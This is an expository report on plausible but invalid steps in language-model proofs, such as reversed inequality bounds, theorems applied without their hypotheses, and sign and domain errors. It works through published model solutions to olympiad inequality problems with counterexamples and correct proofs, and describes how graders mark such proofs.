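# Plausible but invalid proof steps in mathematical solutions written by language models

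## What a proof must establish and how model solutions are graded

A mathematical proof derives a statement from given assumptions and known results, so that anyone who accepts those must also accept the statement. Large language models now write proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, both for competition problems and in research. Many of their solutions are correct, but others look like proofs and yet contain a claim that does not follow from the lines before it, or leave out half of what the problem asked for. The conclusion is often still true, in which case a reader who checks only the answer will find nothing wrong.

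What counts as a fault depends on what the problem obliged the writer to show.

### Four kinds of task

One small problem is enough to illustrate all four. Three positive numbers x, y and z add up to 6. How large can their product xyz be? (The answer is 8.)

The first claim is that *every* such triple has a product of at most 8. Infinitely many triples satisfy the condition, so checking them one by one cannot cover them all. The proof has to be a general argument that uses only what all the triples have in common, which is that the numbers are positive and sum to 6.

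A proof that something *exists* has to establish much less. To show that some triple has a product above 7, it is enough to name 2, 2, 2 and check that the numbers are positive, add up to 6, and have a product of 8. It doesn't matter how the writer found the triple, even if it was a lucky guess.

A "find the maximum" problem combines the two. The writer must prove a bound, that no admissible triple has a product greater than 8, and show attainment by giving an admissible triple whose product is 8. The example alone doesn't rule out a larger product from some untried triple, and a correct bound alone may be larger than the true maximum, as xyz ≤ 100 is here.

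A "find all" problem also has two parts. To find all positive triples with sum 6 and product 8, the writer must check that (2, 2, 2) works and prove that no other triple does.

Refuting a claim reverses the burden. One counterexample disposes of a "for all" statement, while refuting a "there exists" statement takes a general argument.

Olympiad problems tend to combine these obligations. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses the first problem of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) as an example. Given positive integers k and d, the contestant must prove that some N exists such that, for every odd n > N, the digits of nᵏ written in base 2n are all greater than d. The reference solution handles "there exists" in one line by choosing N = 2ᵏ⁻¹(d + 1). Nearly all the work is in proving that the digit condition holds for every odd n > N, which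 cannot be done by testing a few values of n.

### A short valid proof

The proof for the small problem rests on the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, AM-GM for short. For non-negative real numbers a₁, …, aₙ,

(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)/n ≥ ⁿ√(a₁a₂…aₙ),

with equality exactly when all the numbers are equal. The left side is the ordinary average. The right side, the geometric mean, is the n-th root of the product.

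Here is the whole solution:

> Let x, y, z be positive with x + y + z = 6. By AM-GM, ∛(xyz) ≤ (x + y + z)/3 = 2. Cubing both sides preserves the inequality, so xyz ≤ 8. The numbers x = y = z = 2 are positive, add up to 6 and have product 8. Hence the maximum is 8.

The first three sentences give the bound, and the fourth shows that it is attained. The proof can use AM-GM because the numbers are positive. Without that condition the bound is false. For example, −2, −2 and 10 also add up to 6, but their product is 40. The equality case also solves the "find all" version. If xyz = 8, then both means equal 2, so the three numbers are equal and each is 2.

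### Truth and proof

A reader can put three separate questions to a solution like this one, and a faulty solution may pass any two of them.

- Is the statement true? "xyz ≤ 8 for every triple" is true; "xyz ≤ 7 for every triple" is false, because of 2, 2, 2.
- Does it follow from the previous lines? "The triple 1, 2, 3 gives 6 and the triple 2, 2, 2 gives 8, so xyz ≤ 8 for every triple" ends in a true statement that does not follow.
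- Does the whole answer the question asked? "By AM-GM, xyz ≤ 8" is true and follows, but as a complete answer to "find the maximum" it lacks attainment.

A false statement has no valid proof, so a grader can reject any claimed proof of one without finding the mistake. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) ask models to prove claims that recent research papers refute, and a model that claims success scores zero without anyone having to check its mathematics. When the statement is true, a grader has to check the steps of the proof, because an invalid proof can end in the same last line as a valid one.

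### Steps, gaps and why graders disagree

In this report, a *step* is one claim in a written solution together with the reason given for it. A step is *invalid* if its claim does not follow from what precedes it, whether or not the claim is true. Inferring xyz ≤ 8 for every triple from two triples is an invalid step, even though the inequality is true.

A *gap* is a missing justification. A *minor gap* is one that a reader can fill routinely. For example, it would have been acceptable for the solution above to go from ∛(xyz) ≤ 2 to xyz ≤ 8 without mentioning cubes. A *substantial gap* leaves the result unproved. Writing "The product is clearly largest when the three numbers are equal" leaves a substantial gap, because this is what the problem asks the writer to prove.

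Not everyone would agree about that last example, because an expert thinks of AM-GM at once and may feel that nothing is missing. *Argumentation in Mathematical Practice* (2023) discusses Fallis's point that all written proofs leave things out on purpose. Checking a proof means checking what it omits, and readers differ in how much they can fill in. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) note that an expert may prefer the most compressed argument while a novice needs the detail. *Why Do We Believe Theorems?* (2014) lists three reasons why mathematicians disagree over whether a proof is valid: differences in competence, plain mistakes, and standards that change over time (a modern journal would reject some perfectly respectable eighteenth-century proofs).

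Graders of model-written solutions agree much more often on whether a solution succeeds than on what exactly is wrong with it. In *IMProofBench* (2025), which uses research-level problems, several evaluators independently graded 18 questions. They agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the end result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the solution contained incorrect logic. Ospanov and colleagues had two experts mark 48 solutions with deliberately planted errors on a scale from 0 to 7. The experts gave the same mark in 58% of cases and came within one point of each other in 85%. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) asked only for "correct" or "incorrect", and two judges agreed on 90.4% of the proofs that both had read.

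Most disagreements between judges in the Open Proof Corpus, a collection of over 5,000 model-written proofs with human verdicts, arose because one judge had overlooked an error, rather than from differences in taste. The judges worked from written rules about which omissions to tolerate, which probably prevented many disputes over gaps. The researchers estimate from the 90.4% agreement rate that a single judge errs on about 5% of proofs, assuming that judges err independently. The real figure could well be higher, because judges who both miss the same subtle error will agree on the wrong verdict.

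### Three ways of marking a solution

*Final-answer grading* compares the last number or expression in a solution with the known answer. MathArena, a platform run by researchers at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT to test models on mathematics, long used a program for this. According to *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), the program extracted the answer from a marked box, converted it into a symbolic expression and tested whether it was equivalent to the correct one. A language model made the same comparison separately, and a person reviewed the cases where their results differed. Since August 2026 a model has done the comparison alone. On the platform's earlier research questions, its verdict matched the true label for 99.65% of responses.

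The method is therefore nearly perfect at comparing final answers, but it does not check the argument. A solution that tries 1, 2, 3 and then 2, 2, 2 and gives the answer 8 gets full marks, just as the proof above does. Problems that begin "prove that …" usually have no final answer to compare. The method is attractive because it costs less than having experts grade proofs. MathArena has retired its competition benchmarks, and Dekoninck and colleagues chose the three that replaced them so that no expert has to grade every proof: one set of final-answer questions, the set of false claims described earlier, and one set of proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program checks the proof. They acknowledge that the final-answer set cannot measure whether a model can write a complete proof.

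*Proof grading* marks the whole argument. The grader, a person or a model, receives the problem and the solution, and often a reference solution and a marking scheme that allots points for specific results. For the USAMO problem above, one point goes to a closed-form expression for each digit. Ospanov and colleagues call grading with a reference solution and marking scheme the "Full" setting, and grading with only the problem and the solution the "Blind" setting. A valid proof may take a route that the marking scheme's author never thought of, so the instructions for model graders in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) describe the scheme as "advisory guidance, not a script".

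The grader either judges the proof correct or incorrect, or gives it a mark, usually from 0 to 7 as at the olympiads. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) divides that scale into four bands: 0 is incorrect, 1 to 3 partial progress, 4 to 6 nearly complete, and 7 fully correct. Other scales are divided differently. Evaluators in *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of university-level proofs, gave 0.25 out of 1 for a fundamental logical failure and 0.9 for an oversight in the exposition, so an invalid argument scored much lower than a badly written one.

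A single mark does not show where a solution went wrong, and two solutions that each score 3 points may have failed in different places. For this reason, the two human judges who grade each competition proof for MathArena write a justification next to the score. The mark also depends on the grader noticing the error, because a solution with an invalid step looks like a 7 to a grader who misses that step.

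In *step-level checking*, the checker receives the problem and the solution divided into steps, and returns either a verdict on each step or the position of the first wrong one. A process reward model is trained to do this and returns a numerical score for each step. Petrov and colleagues give a usable criterion for a sound step: it should follow from the problem statement, a previous step, or a standard mathematical fact. In principle, applying this criterion catches true claims that do not follow, which final-answer grading cannot do, and also locates the fault. But it can miss omissions, because it only assesses the steps that are present. If a solution stops at "By AM-GM, xyz ≤ 8" and leaves out the other half of the proof, it contains no wrong step. Petrov and colleagues also check the final answer, and count a solution as correct only if it passes both checks.

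### What MathArena's graders penalise

The MathArena researchers have published their rules for which gaps in a proof to forgive. The rules appear in almost the same words in three places: the Open Proof Corpus guidelines for human judges, INSAIT's public page *How to Use the Grading Tool*, and a prompt Balunovic and colleagues used to have models choose the better of two proofs for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

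Three kinds of fault cost about a point each and do not sink a proof:

- a small computational mistake that is easy to fix;
- a missed edge case that is easy to prove or disprove;
- a skipped step that follows without much reasoning or manual work.

Four others make a proof incorrect or, in the version for models, call for a severe penalty:

- calling a step trivial when it is not immediately obvious;
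- leaving out computations heavy in algebra, even if the solution outlines the method;
- generalising from a pattern without describing it rigorously or proving the properties it needs;
- citing a source or theorem that does not exist or that a quick online search does not turn up.

A proof may cite any theorem that has a Wikipedia article without proving it, so the proof above may cite AM-GM. The solution that tries two triples and generalises fails under the third rule of the second list, and "clearly largest when the three numbers are equal" very likely fails under the first. The researchers had told the models not to skip steps or call them trivial, and to admit when they were unsure of one. If a model skips a step anyway, the judges are instructed to assume that it does not know how to derive it.

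Neither list includes the case where the writer proves the bound in a maximum problem but forgets to show that it is attained. The size of a gap like this depends on the problem as well as on the reader. For xyz, the omission takes one line to repair, and a lenient judge could treat it like an easy edge case. In a problem where the extremal example takes a page to construct, the same omission leaves half the problem unsolved.

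The lists also set no threshold for "correct". Under the guidelines for human judges, a proof that would earn 5 or more points out of 7 counts as correct, though INSAIT's form allows only 6 or 7 (correct) and 0 or 1 (incorrect). In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), the model judges could also give only 0, 1, 6 or 7, and a proof passed only if all three judgments passed it. Out of 1,000 cases, the judges passed 45 proofs that the human grader had failed. The human grader had given 32 of those a 4 or a 5. The judges couldn't give these scores, so they had to round a mostly right proof with a gap down to 1 or up to 6. A proof worth 5 points failed in that study but would have counted as correct in the Open Proof Corpus, so percentages of "correct proofs" from different studies are not directly comparable.

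## Misuse of named inequalities

Solutions to olympiad inequalities rely on a small stock of classical theorems, such as AM-GM. Each theorem requires certain conditions and bounds an expression from one side only, so a solution can name the right theorem, copy its formula correctly and still contain an invalid step. Two lists of errors in model-written proofs cover such steps. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses "invalid inequality bound" for a bound that points the wrong way or lacks justification, and "theorem misapplication" for a lemma used where its hypotheses do not hold. *Can LLMs Prove Robotic Path Planning Optimality?* (2026), a benchmark of research-level proofs about path-planning algorithms, counts incorrect inequality directions separately from missing edge cases and unsupported inferences. Neither list has a separate class for solutions that derive two correct bounds but combine them in a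 way that proves nothing.

### The theorems and their conditions

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality holds for all real numbers a₁, …, aₙ and b₁, …, bₙ:

(a₁b₁ + … + aₙbₙ)² ≤ (a₁² + … + aₙ²)(b₁² + … + bₙ²).

This form has no sign condition to forget. But many solutions use a version for fractions,

x₁²/y₁ + … + xₙ²/yₙ ≥ (x₁ + … + xₙ)²/(y₁ + … + yₙ),

and this one requires every yᵢ to be positive. With x₁ = x₂ = 1, y₁ = 2 and y₂ = −1, the left side is −1/2 and the right side is 4.

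Jensen's inequality concerns a function f and numbers x₁, …, xₙ in some interval. If f is convex on the whole interval, meaning that its graph never rises above the straight line between two of its points, then

(f(x₁) + … + f(xₙ))/n ≥ f((x₁ + … + xₙ)/n).

If f is concave, the inequality reverses. For a function with a second derivative, convexity means that f″ ≥ 0 at every point of the interval. A writer may forget to check the whole interval and look at f″ only near the average, or not at all.

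Chebyshev's sum inequality compares two lists. If a₁ ≥ … ≥ aₙ and b₁ ≥ … ≥ bₙ, then the average of the products is at least the product of the averages:

(a₁b₁ + … + aₙbₙ)/n ≥ ((a₁ + … + aₙ)/n) · ((b₁ + … + bₙ)/n).

Chebyshev's sum inequality, under which the average product of two lists is at least the product of their averages, requires both lists to be in the same order. If one rises while the other falls, the inequality is reversed. For example, the lists 1, 2 and 2, 1 have an average product of 2, but the product of their averages is 2.25. In a symmetric problem, a writer may assume a ≥ b ≥ c without checking that the second list is in the same order. Under that assumption, 1/(b+c), 1/(c+a), 1/(a+b) also fall, but 1/(1+a), 1/(1+b), 1/(1+c) rise.

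AM-GM needs non-negative terms. In the problem with x + y + z = 6 the statement supplied this condition, but sometimes the solver has to secure it. Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, give an example in IneqMath, their collection of olympiad-level inequality problems. Five positive numbers add up to 5, and the task is to find the best upper bound for abc + bcd + cde + dea + eab, which is 5. The reference solution rewrites the expression as

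e(a+c)(b+d) + bc(a+d−e)

and applies AM-GM to the three factors b, c and a+d−e. The last factor could be negative, so the solution begins by letting e be the smallest of the five numbers. (It may do so because the expression is unchanged when the letters move round in a circle.) Without that opening line the step can fail. Take a = d = 0.05, b = 0.1, c = 0.8 and e = 4. The factors are 0.1, 0.8 and −3.9, and their product is about −0.31, which is greater than the cube of their average, −1.

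### Bounds that point the wrong way

Dekoninck and colleagues print part of a solution by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Here a, b and c are positive numbers with abc = 1, and the solution sets out to show that

(a+b)/(a+b+1) + (b+c)/(b+c+1) + (c+a)/(c+a+1) ≥ 2.

The first half is sound. By AM-GM, a + b + 1 ≥ 3∛(ab), so 1/(a+b+1) ≤ 1/(3∛(ab)), which equals ∛c/3 because abc = 1. Since (a+b)/(a+b+1) = 1 − 1/(a+b+1), this fraction is at least 1 − ∛c/3, and the other two have similar bounds. Adding the three bounds shows that the sum is at least 3 − S/3, where S = ∛a + ∛b + ∛c.

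The model then applies AM-GM again and gets S ≥ 3, which is also correct because the three cube roots have product 1. It concludes that the sum is at least 3 − 3/3 = 2. But S has a minus sign in front of it, so S ≥ 3 makes 3 − S/3 *at most* 2. At a = 8, b = 1, c = 1/8, for example, S is 3.5. The true sum is about 2.32, which is above 2 as claimed, but the argument shows only that it is at least about 1.83.

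Changing one sign will not repair this proof. The bound 3 − S/3 equals 2 only when a = b = c = 1 and is smaller everywhere else. At a = 1000, b = 1, c = 1/1000 it is −0.7, which says nothing about a sum of positive fractions. A correct proof needs a better estimate of the denominators:

> Put a = x³, b = y³, c = z³ with x, y, z positive, so xyz = 1. Since x² − xy + y² ≥ xy, we have x³ + y³ = (x+y)(x² − xy + y²) ≥ xy(x+y). Adding 1 = xyz gives x³ + y³ + 1 ≥ xy(x+y+z). Hence 1/(a+b+1) ≤ 1/(xy(x+y+z)) = z/(x+y+z). The other two reciprocals satisfy the corresponding bounds, so the three add up to at most 1. The original sum is 3 minus their total, so it is at least 2.

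This is the fifth problem of the 1997 USAMO in a different form. *Proving Olympiad Algebraic Inequalities without Human Demonstrations* (2024) includes a proof of that problem by AIPS, a program that proves inequalities by applying theorems and algebraic transformations. The proof relies on the same replacement of x³ + y³ by xy(x+y).

Dekoninck and colleagues call such unjustified reversals "a frequent issue" but give no count. They also write that the reversals lead to incorrect final answers, which does not fit their own example, because the inequality DeepSeek-R1 tried to prove is true.

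*Proving Olympiad Algebraic Inequalities without Human Demonstrations* contains older examples, from models long since superseded. All of them concern the second problem of the 1995 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO): for positive a, b, c with abc = 1, show that

1/(a³(b+c)) + 1/(b³(c+a)) + 1/(c³(a+b)) ≥ 3/2.

GPT-4 correctly rewrites the last term as a³b³/(a+b) and applies AM-GM to the denominator to get a + b ≥ 2√(ab). It then writes √(ab) as c, although abc = 1 makes it 1/√c, and replaces the denominator a + b with 2c while keeping the sign ≥. Even if a + b ≥ 2c were true, this replacement would give an upper bound on the fraction, and the problem asks for a lower one. GPT-4 also writes a³b³ as c³ instead of 1/c³, and derives that the whole sum is at least (a² + b² + c²)/2. AM-GM correctly bounds this expression below by 3/2, but the sum can be smaller than the expression. At a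 = b = 1/2, c = 4, the sum is about 3.57 and (a² + b² + c²)/2 is 8.25.

GPT-4 Turbo makes the same reversal. Its algebra is also wrong, but the proof would fail even with correct algebra. The first term should be (bc)³/(b+c), and b + c ≥ 2√(bc) again gives only an upper bound, (bc)^(5/2)/2.

Gemini 1.5 Pro inverts an inequality incorrectly, even though it includes a reminder to flip the sign. Here T is the sum in the problem and Q is ab/c + bc/a + ca/b. Near the end, the model has Q/3 ≥ 3/T, inverts both sides, and writes T ≥ 3/2. Inverting actually gives T ≥ 9/Q, which provides no positive constant lower bound on T because Q can be arbitrarily large. The inequality Q/3 ≥ 3/T is also false, since at a = b = c = 1 it becomes 1 ≥ 2.

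Testing a = b = c = 1 would expose the mistake in Gemini's solution but not the ones in the GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 solutions. At that point both sides of every inequality in those two arguments are equal, so each inequality still holds when its sign is reversed. Contest inequalities often have their equality case where all the variables are equal, so the most natural test point often cannot reveal a reversed sign. Unequal values such as 8, 1, 1/8 are much more useful.

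The IMO problem has a short correct solution. Substituting x = 1/a, y = 1/b, z = 1/c gives xyz = 1 and turns the first term into x²/(y+z). The denominators are positive, so the fraction form of Cauchy-Schwarz shows that the sum is at least (x+y+z)²/(2(x+y+z)) = (x+y+z)/2. AM-GM then bounds the numerator from below, as the problem requires, giving x+y+z ≥ 3 and a sum of at least 3/2.

If the denominator is the only natural place for AM-GM, there is a standard way round. Sheng and colleagues have a reference solution for the inequality

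a²/(a+2b³) + b²/(b+2c³) + c²/(c+2a³) ≥ 1, where a, b, c are positive and a + b + c = 3.

Applying AM-GM directly to a + 2b³ would give an upper bound on the first fraction, but the proof needs a lower bound. The solution therefore writes the fraction as a − 2ab³/(a+2b³). AM-GM gives a + b³ + b³ ≥ 3a^(1/3)b², so the subtracted part is at most (2/3)a^(2/3)b, and the fraction is at least a − (2/3)a^(2/3)b. AM-GM also gives a^(2/3) ≤ (2a+1)/3. Adding the three terms gives a lower bound of 3 − (2/9)(2(ab+bc+ca) + 3), which is at least 1 because ab + bc + ca ≤ 3 when a + b + c = 3. DeepSeek-R1 used the same method in the first half of its solution, writing each fraction as 1 minus a reciprocal, but then failed to account for the minus sign.

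### Theorems used without their hypotheses

When a proof skips a hypothesis, the conclusion may still be true in one problem but false in another that looks almost the same. Let f(t) = 1/(1+t²), and suppose a, b, c are non-negative with a + b + c = 3. A model might write, "By Jensen, f(a) + f(b) + f(c) ≥ 3f(1) = 3/2."

The inequality is true, but Jensen does not prove it. The second derivative is

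f″(t) = (6t² − 2)/(1+t²)³,

which is negative for t between 0 and 1/√3, or about 0.58. The variables can take any values from 0 to 3, so f is not convex on the whole interval. It is convex near the average, t = 1, and a writer who checks only there will see nothing amiss.

If the condition is changed to a + b + c = 1, the same sentence gives f(a) + f(b) + f(c) ≥ 3f(1/3) = 2.7. This time the inequality is false, because at (1, 0, 0) the sum is 1/2 + 1 + 1 = 2.5.

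Both problems have a valid solution that avoids convexity altogether. For t ≥ 0,

f(t) − (1 − t/2) = t(t−1)²/(2(1+t²)) ≥ 0,

so f(t) ≥ 1 − t/2. Adding this up for a, b and c gives at least 3 − 3/2 = 3/2 in the first problem and at least 3 − 1/2 = 5/2 in the second. The triples (1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0) attain these values.

In the second problem the false bound of 2.7 is actually the *maximum*. To see this, compare f with its tangent at t = 1/3:

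(1.08 − 0.54t) − f(t) = (3t−1)²(0.08 − 0.06t)/(1+t²),

which is never negative for t between 0 and 1. Adding up the tangent values gives 3.24 − 0.54 = 2.7 as an upper bound, and three equal numbers attain it. The invalid use of Jensen has therefore found the largest value of the sum and presented it as the smallest.

This pair is constructed. None of the model solutions that Sheng and colleagues print skips the hypothesis of Jensen or Chebyshev in quite this way, so the published examples do not show how often models do it. The nearest case is a solution by o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, to the following problem: for positive a and b with a + b = 1, find the largest C such that

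(a + 1/a)² + (b + 1/b)² ≥ C.

The model writes that the expression is symmetric about a = 1/2, so any extreme value must occur there, and that "checking the second derivative" confirms a minimum, but it never computes the second derivative. Symmetry alone does not prove that the minimum is at a = 1/2, since a symmetric function can have pairs of minima on either side of the centre. The answer, 25/2, is correct.

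After Sheng and colleagues showed the model a worked solution to another problem, it wrote a valid Jensen proof. It set h(x) = (x + 1/x)² = x² + 2 + 1/x² and computed h″(x) = 2 + 6/x⁴, which is positive for every x > 0, before applying Jensen to get h(a) + h(b) ≥ 2h(1/2) = 25/2. Sheng and colleagues say the worked solution contains a careful convexity argument, but the printed version contains only Cauchy-Schwarz. The model may have picked up a general habit of justifying its steps, or the second attempt may have gone better by chance, and one pair of solutions is not enough to tell which.

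AIPS, the inequality-proving program, states the condition each time it uses Jensen in its printed proofs. One entry applies Jensen to x(a+b+c+d−x) and records that the second derivative is negative for 0 < x < a+b+c+d, which is the full range of the variables. For a Korean olympiad problem from 2011 it uses a straight-line bound instead. The task is to show that

1/(a²−4a+9) + 1/(b²−4b+9) + 1/(c²−4c+9) ≤ 7/18 when a + b + c = 1

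for non-negative a, b, c. The program uses 1/(x²−4x+9) ≤ (2+x)/18, where the left side minus the right side is −x(x−1)²/(18(x²−4x+9)). Adding the three bounds gives 7/18. Here too the equal triple is not the extreme case: it gives 27/70, about 0.386, while (1, 0, 0) gives 7/18, about 0.389. A solver who assumed the function was concave and applied Jensen would "prove" an upper bound of 27/70, which is false by a margin of three thousandths.

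A writer cannot skip such conditions in a formal proof language. In Lean, anyone who applies the library's weighted AM-GM theorem must also prove that the weights and terms are non-negative and that the weights add up to 1. That seems to have been hard for the models tested in *Ineq-Comp* (2025), a benchmark of inequalities in Lean. Only one of them, Kimina, could apply the library's AM-GM correctly. Its printed proof shows that (2/5)x + (2/5)y + (1/5)z ≥ x^(2/5) y^(2/5) z^(1/5) for positive x, y, z, which is the theorem itself with particular weights. Part of the difficulty may have been finding the theorem and matching its exact form, so the result does not measure how often models overlook a hypothesis in ordinary prose.

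Sometimes the missing condition belongs to the problem. Another solution in the appendix by Sheng and colleagues looks for the largest C with

x/√(4x+5y) + y/√(4y+5z) + z/√(4z+5x) ≥ C, where x, y, z are positive and xy + yz + zx ≥ 3.

The solution reaches 3∛(abc/√(779abc)), apparently from AM-GM with the variables renamed, and simplifies this to 3∛(1/√779). The simplification is correct only if abc = 1, which the problem does not state. AM-GM bounds a sum from below using a product, so it gives a positive constant bound only if the product stays away from zero. Here the problem's condition allows x = y = √3 with z close to 0, which makes the product of the three fractions arbitrarily small.

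The solution ends with C ≈ 1.0845. This is too large, because at x = y = z = 1 each fraction is 1/3 and the sum is 1. The last calculation is also wrong, since 3 · 779^(−1/6) is about 0.989. Sheng and colleagues print the solution to make a point about decimal approximation and mention neither error.

### Correct bounds combined incorrectly

Inequalities that point the same way can be added: from A ≥ B and C ≥ D it follows that A + C ≥ B + D. They can also be linked in a chain, so that A ≥ B and B ≥ C give A ≥ C. Multiplying them requires more care. *Ineq-Comp* includes the problem of showing that

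(x+y)(1/x+1/y)(a+b)(1/a+1/b) ≥ 16

for positive x, y, a, b. One model proves that each pair of brackets has a product of at least 4 and multiplies the two results, which is valid because all the quantities are positive. Without positive quantities it would not be: −1 ≥ −2 and −1 ≥ −3 are both true, but 1 ≥ 6 is not.

Let A be the original sum, B be 3 − S/3, and C be 2. DeepSeek-R1 proved that A ≥ B and that C ≥ B, and concluded that A ≥ C. The conclusion does not follow, because either A or C could be the larger when both are at least B.

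The fault is harder to see when the two bounds concern different parts of an expression. In another IneqMath problem, a, b and c are the sides of a triangle with a + b + c = 3, and the task is to find the largest C such that

a² + b² + c² + 4abc/3 ≥ C.

Sheng and colleagues gave o4-mini a theorem about means as a hint, and the model correctly derived from it that a² + b² + c² ≥ 3 and abc ≤ 1. It then added these inequalities and concluded that the expression is at least 3 + 4/3 = 13/3, which is the correct answer.

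But the second fact is an upper bound on abc, so it shows that 4abc/3 is at most 4/3, whereas the proof requires it to be at least 4/3. Together, the two facts show only that the expression is at least 3 + 4abc/3. Since this lower bound is itself at most 13/3, they don't rule out a value below 13/3, or about 4.33. For the triangle with sides 1.4, 1.4 and 0.2, the lower bound is only about 3.52, while the expression is about 4.48.

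The step is unsafe because the same reasoning can lead to a false inequality. If the coefficient 4/3 is replaced by 3, combining the same two facts in the same way would "prove" that a² + b² + c² + 3abc ≥ 6 for every triangle with a + b + c = 3. But the triangle with sides 0.8, 0.8 and 1.4 gives 3.24 + 2.688 = 5.928, which is less than 6.

Sheng and colleagues mark the solution with the coefficient 4/3 as correct. Elsewhere in the appendix they give a valid proof of the same inequality, and it shows where an upper bound from AM-GM is useful. Put a = x + y, b = y + z, c = z + x. For the sides of a triangle, x, y and z are positive, and they add up to 3/2. Multiplying out gives

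a² + b² + c² + 4abc/3 = (4/3)((x+y+z)³ − xyz).

By AM-GM, xyz ≤ 1/8. Because xyz is subtracted, this upper bound gives a lower bound of (4/3)(27/8 − 1/8) = 13/3 on the expression. The expression equals 13/3 when all three sides are 1. The model's solution also uses AM-GM to bound a product from above, but there the product is added.

### Hints that name a theorem

A model given a theorem may still misapply it. When Sheng and colleagues gave models the theorems that annotators had marked as relevant to each of 200 training problems, the share of solutions that passed all their checks rose, by as much as 11 percentage points for o3-mini. For another 40 problems, they supplied the most common theorems in the training set, whether or not these suited the problem. With one or two such theorems, o3-mini, o4-mini and Grok 3 mini did worse, which the researchers described as "likely due to misapplication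 or distraction". With only 40 problems, each solution counts for 2.5 percentage points, so a few unlucky attempts could explain a small drop.

They illustrate the harm with two attempts by o4-mini at one problem, which asks how

(b+c)/√((a+b)(a+c)) + (c+a)/√((b+c)(b+a)) + (a+b)/√((c+a)(c+b))

compares with 2(2a/(2b+c) + 2b/(2c+a) + 2c/(2a+b)) for positive a, b, c. Given the theorem about means, the model checks a = b = c = 1, where the two sides are 3 and 4. It then asserts that "a more detailed inequality-chasing via AM–GM" shows that the first expression is always smaller. It does not say which terms it would apply AM-GM to, or what would follow. Sheng and colleagues rightly mark this attempt as incorrect.

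They mark the attempt without the theorem as correct, but it is invalid too. It rests on the claim that, for all positive u, v, w,

(v+w)/√((u+v)(u+w)) < 2u/(2v+w) + 2u/(2w+v).

The claim is false at u = 1, v = w = 3, where the left side is 1.5 and the right side is 4/9. The identity the model uses to support it cannot be right either, because doubling u, v and w halves one side and leaves the other unchanged. The pair therefore does not show a hint making a sound proof unsound. The example of a hint that helped also fails, because it is the triangle problem with the wrongly combined bounds.

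Human authors also make mistakes with these inequalities. *Brains vs. Bytes* (Mahdavi, Daliri et al., 2025) illustrates a calculation mistake with a made-up solution to the problem with x + y + z = 6. The solution correctly derives ∛(xyz) ≤ 2 from AM-GM, then squares both sides instead of cubing them and concludes that xyz ≤ 4. The triple (2, 2, 2), whose product is 8, is a counterexample. The paper's commentary mistakenly gives 27 as the correct bound, when the maximum is 8.

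## Sign, domain and algebra errors

Named theorems are stated with their conditions, but writers seldom state the conditions for the rules of ordinary algebra, because multiplying, dividing and squaring cause no trouble when every number is positive. An invalid step can therefore look like routine simplification.

### Steps that need a condition

Multiplying both sides of an inequality by a positive number keeps its direction, but multiplying by a negative number reverses it, so the writer has to treat both cases if the multiplier's sign is unknown.

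> 1/x < 1. Multiply both sides by x: 1 < x.

This loses every negative x. At x = −1, for example, the left side is −1, which is less than 1. The full solution is x > 1 or x < 0.

Subtracting one inequality from another can give a false result whatever the signs of the numbers. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorts faulty proofs into ten types of error and illustrates one type with the step from a < b and c < d to a − c < b − d. The paper describes this step as "false when c, d are negative", but it can also fail when all the numbers are positive. For example, 1 < 2 and 1 < 3 would give 0 < −1. The original inequalities do imply a − d < b − c.

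Dividing by an expression requires that it is not zero.

> x² = 3x. Divide both sides by x: x = 3.

The lost solution is x = 0. One model solution that Sheng and colleagues print handles this correctly. It divides an inequality by t³, where t could be zero, and notes that this requires t > 0. Nothing goes missing, because at t = 0 the inequality reads 1 ≥ 0. (The solution fails for a different reason, since it considers only the case where all three variables are equal.)

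Squaring keeps the direction of an inequality when both sides are non-negative. Otherwise it may not. For example, −3 < 2, but 9 > 4. Taking roots can lose half of the solutions.

> x² > 4. Take square roots: x > 2.

The condition |x| > 2 includes negative numbers such as x = −3, which x > 2 excludes. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of university-level proof problems, describes a model that replaced |x| > M with x > M and so never considered what happens as x tends to −∞. A function can behave very differently there. For example, e⁻ˣ is tiny for large positive x but enormous for large negative x. Kong and colleagues class this error as misreading the problem, so a count of algebra mistakes in their data would leave it out.

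Squaring an equation can also add solutions. In their instructions for comparing final answers, Sheng and colleagues suggest squaring two expressions to test whether they are equal. Their example is √(3/2) and 3/(2√2), whose squares are 3/2 and 9/8, so the expressions differ. That inference is valid, but equal squares alone would not prove that two expressions are equal, because 2 and −2 have the same square.

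A related error is to start from the claim and simplify it until an obviously true statement appears. This is a good way to find a proof, but the argument is valid only if every step can be reversed.

> Claim: x + 1/x ≥ 2. Multiply both sides by x: x² + 1 ≥ 2x. So (x − 1)² ≥ 0, which is true.

The steps can be reversed and the claim holds when x is positive. The claim does not hold for every non-zero x, since x = −1 gives −2, but the argument still ends in a true statement.

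The same fault occurs in more advanced work. Kong and colleagues print a model's proof that the circle is the shortest closed curve around a given area. The model argues that a shortest curve must have constant curvature and must therefore be a circle, but it never proves that a shortest curve exists. Perron's paradox shows why this matters. If N is the largest positive integer, then N² cannot exceed N, so N = 1. Every step after the assumption is correct, but the conclusion is false because there is no largest positive integer.

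The expert who annotated the proof called this error fatal but called an earlier sign error recoverable. In that earlier step, the model defines a vector pointing to one side of the curve but uses the curvature formula for the other side, so it gets a curvature of λ instead of −λ. The wrong sign does not invalidate the argument, which needs only that the curvature is constant.

### Domains and missing cases

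A correct inequality can give a wrong answer if the equality case lies outside the domain.

> For x ≥ 2, AM-GM gives x + 1/x ≥ 2, so the minimum is 2.

The inequality is true, but equality requires x = 1, which the problem excludes. The minimum is 5/2, at x = 2, because

x + 1/x − 5/2 = (x − 2)(2x − 1)/(2x),

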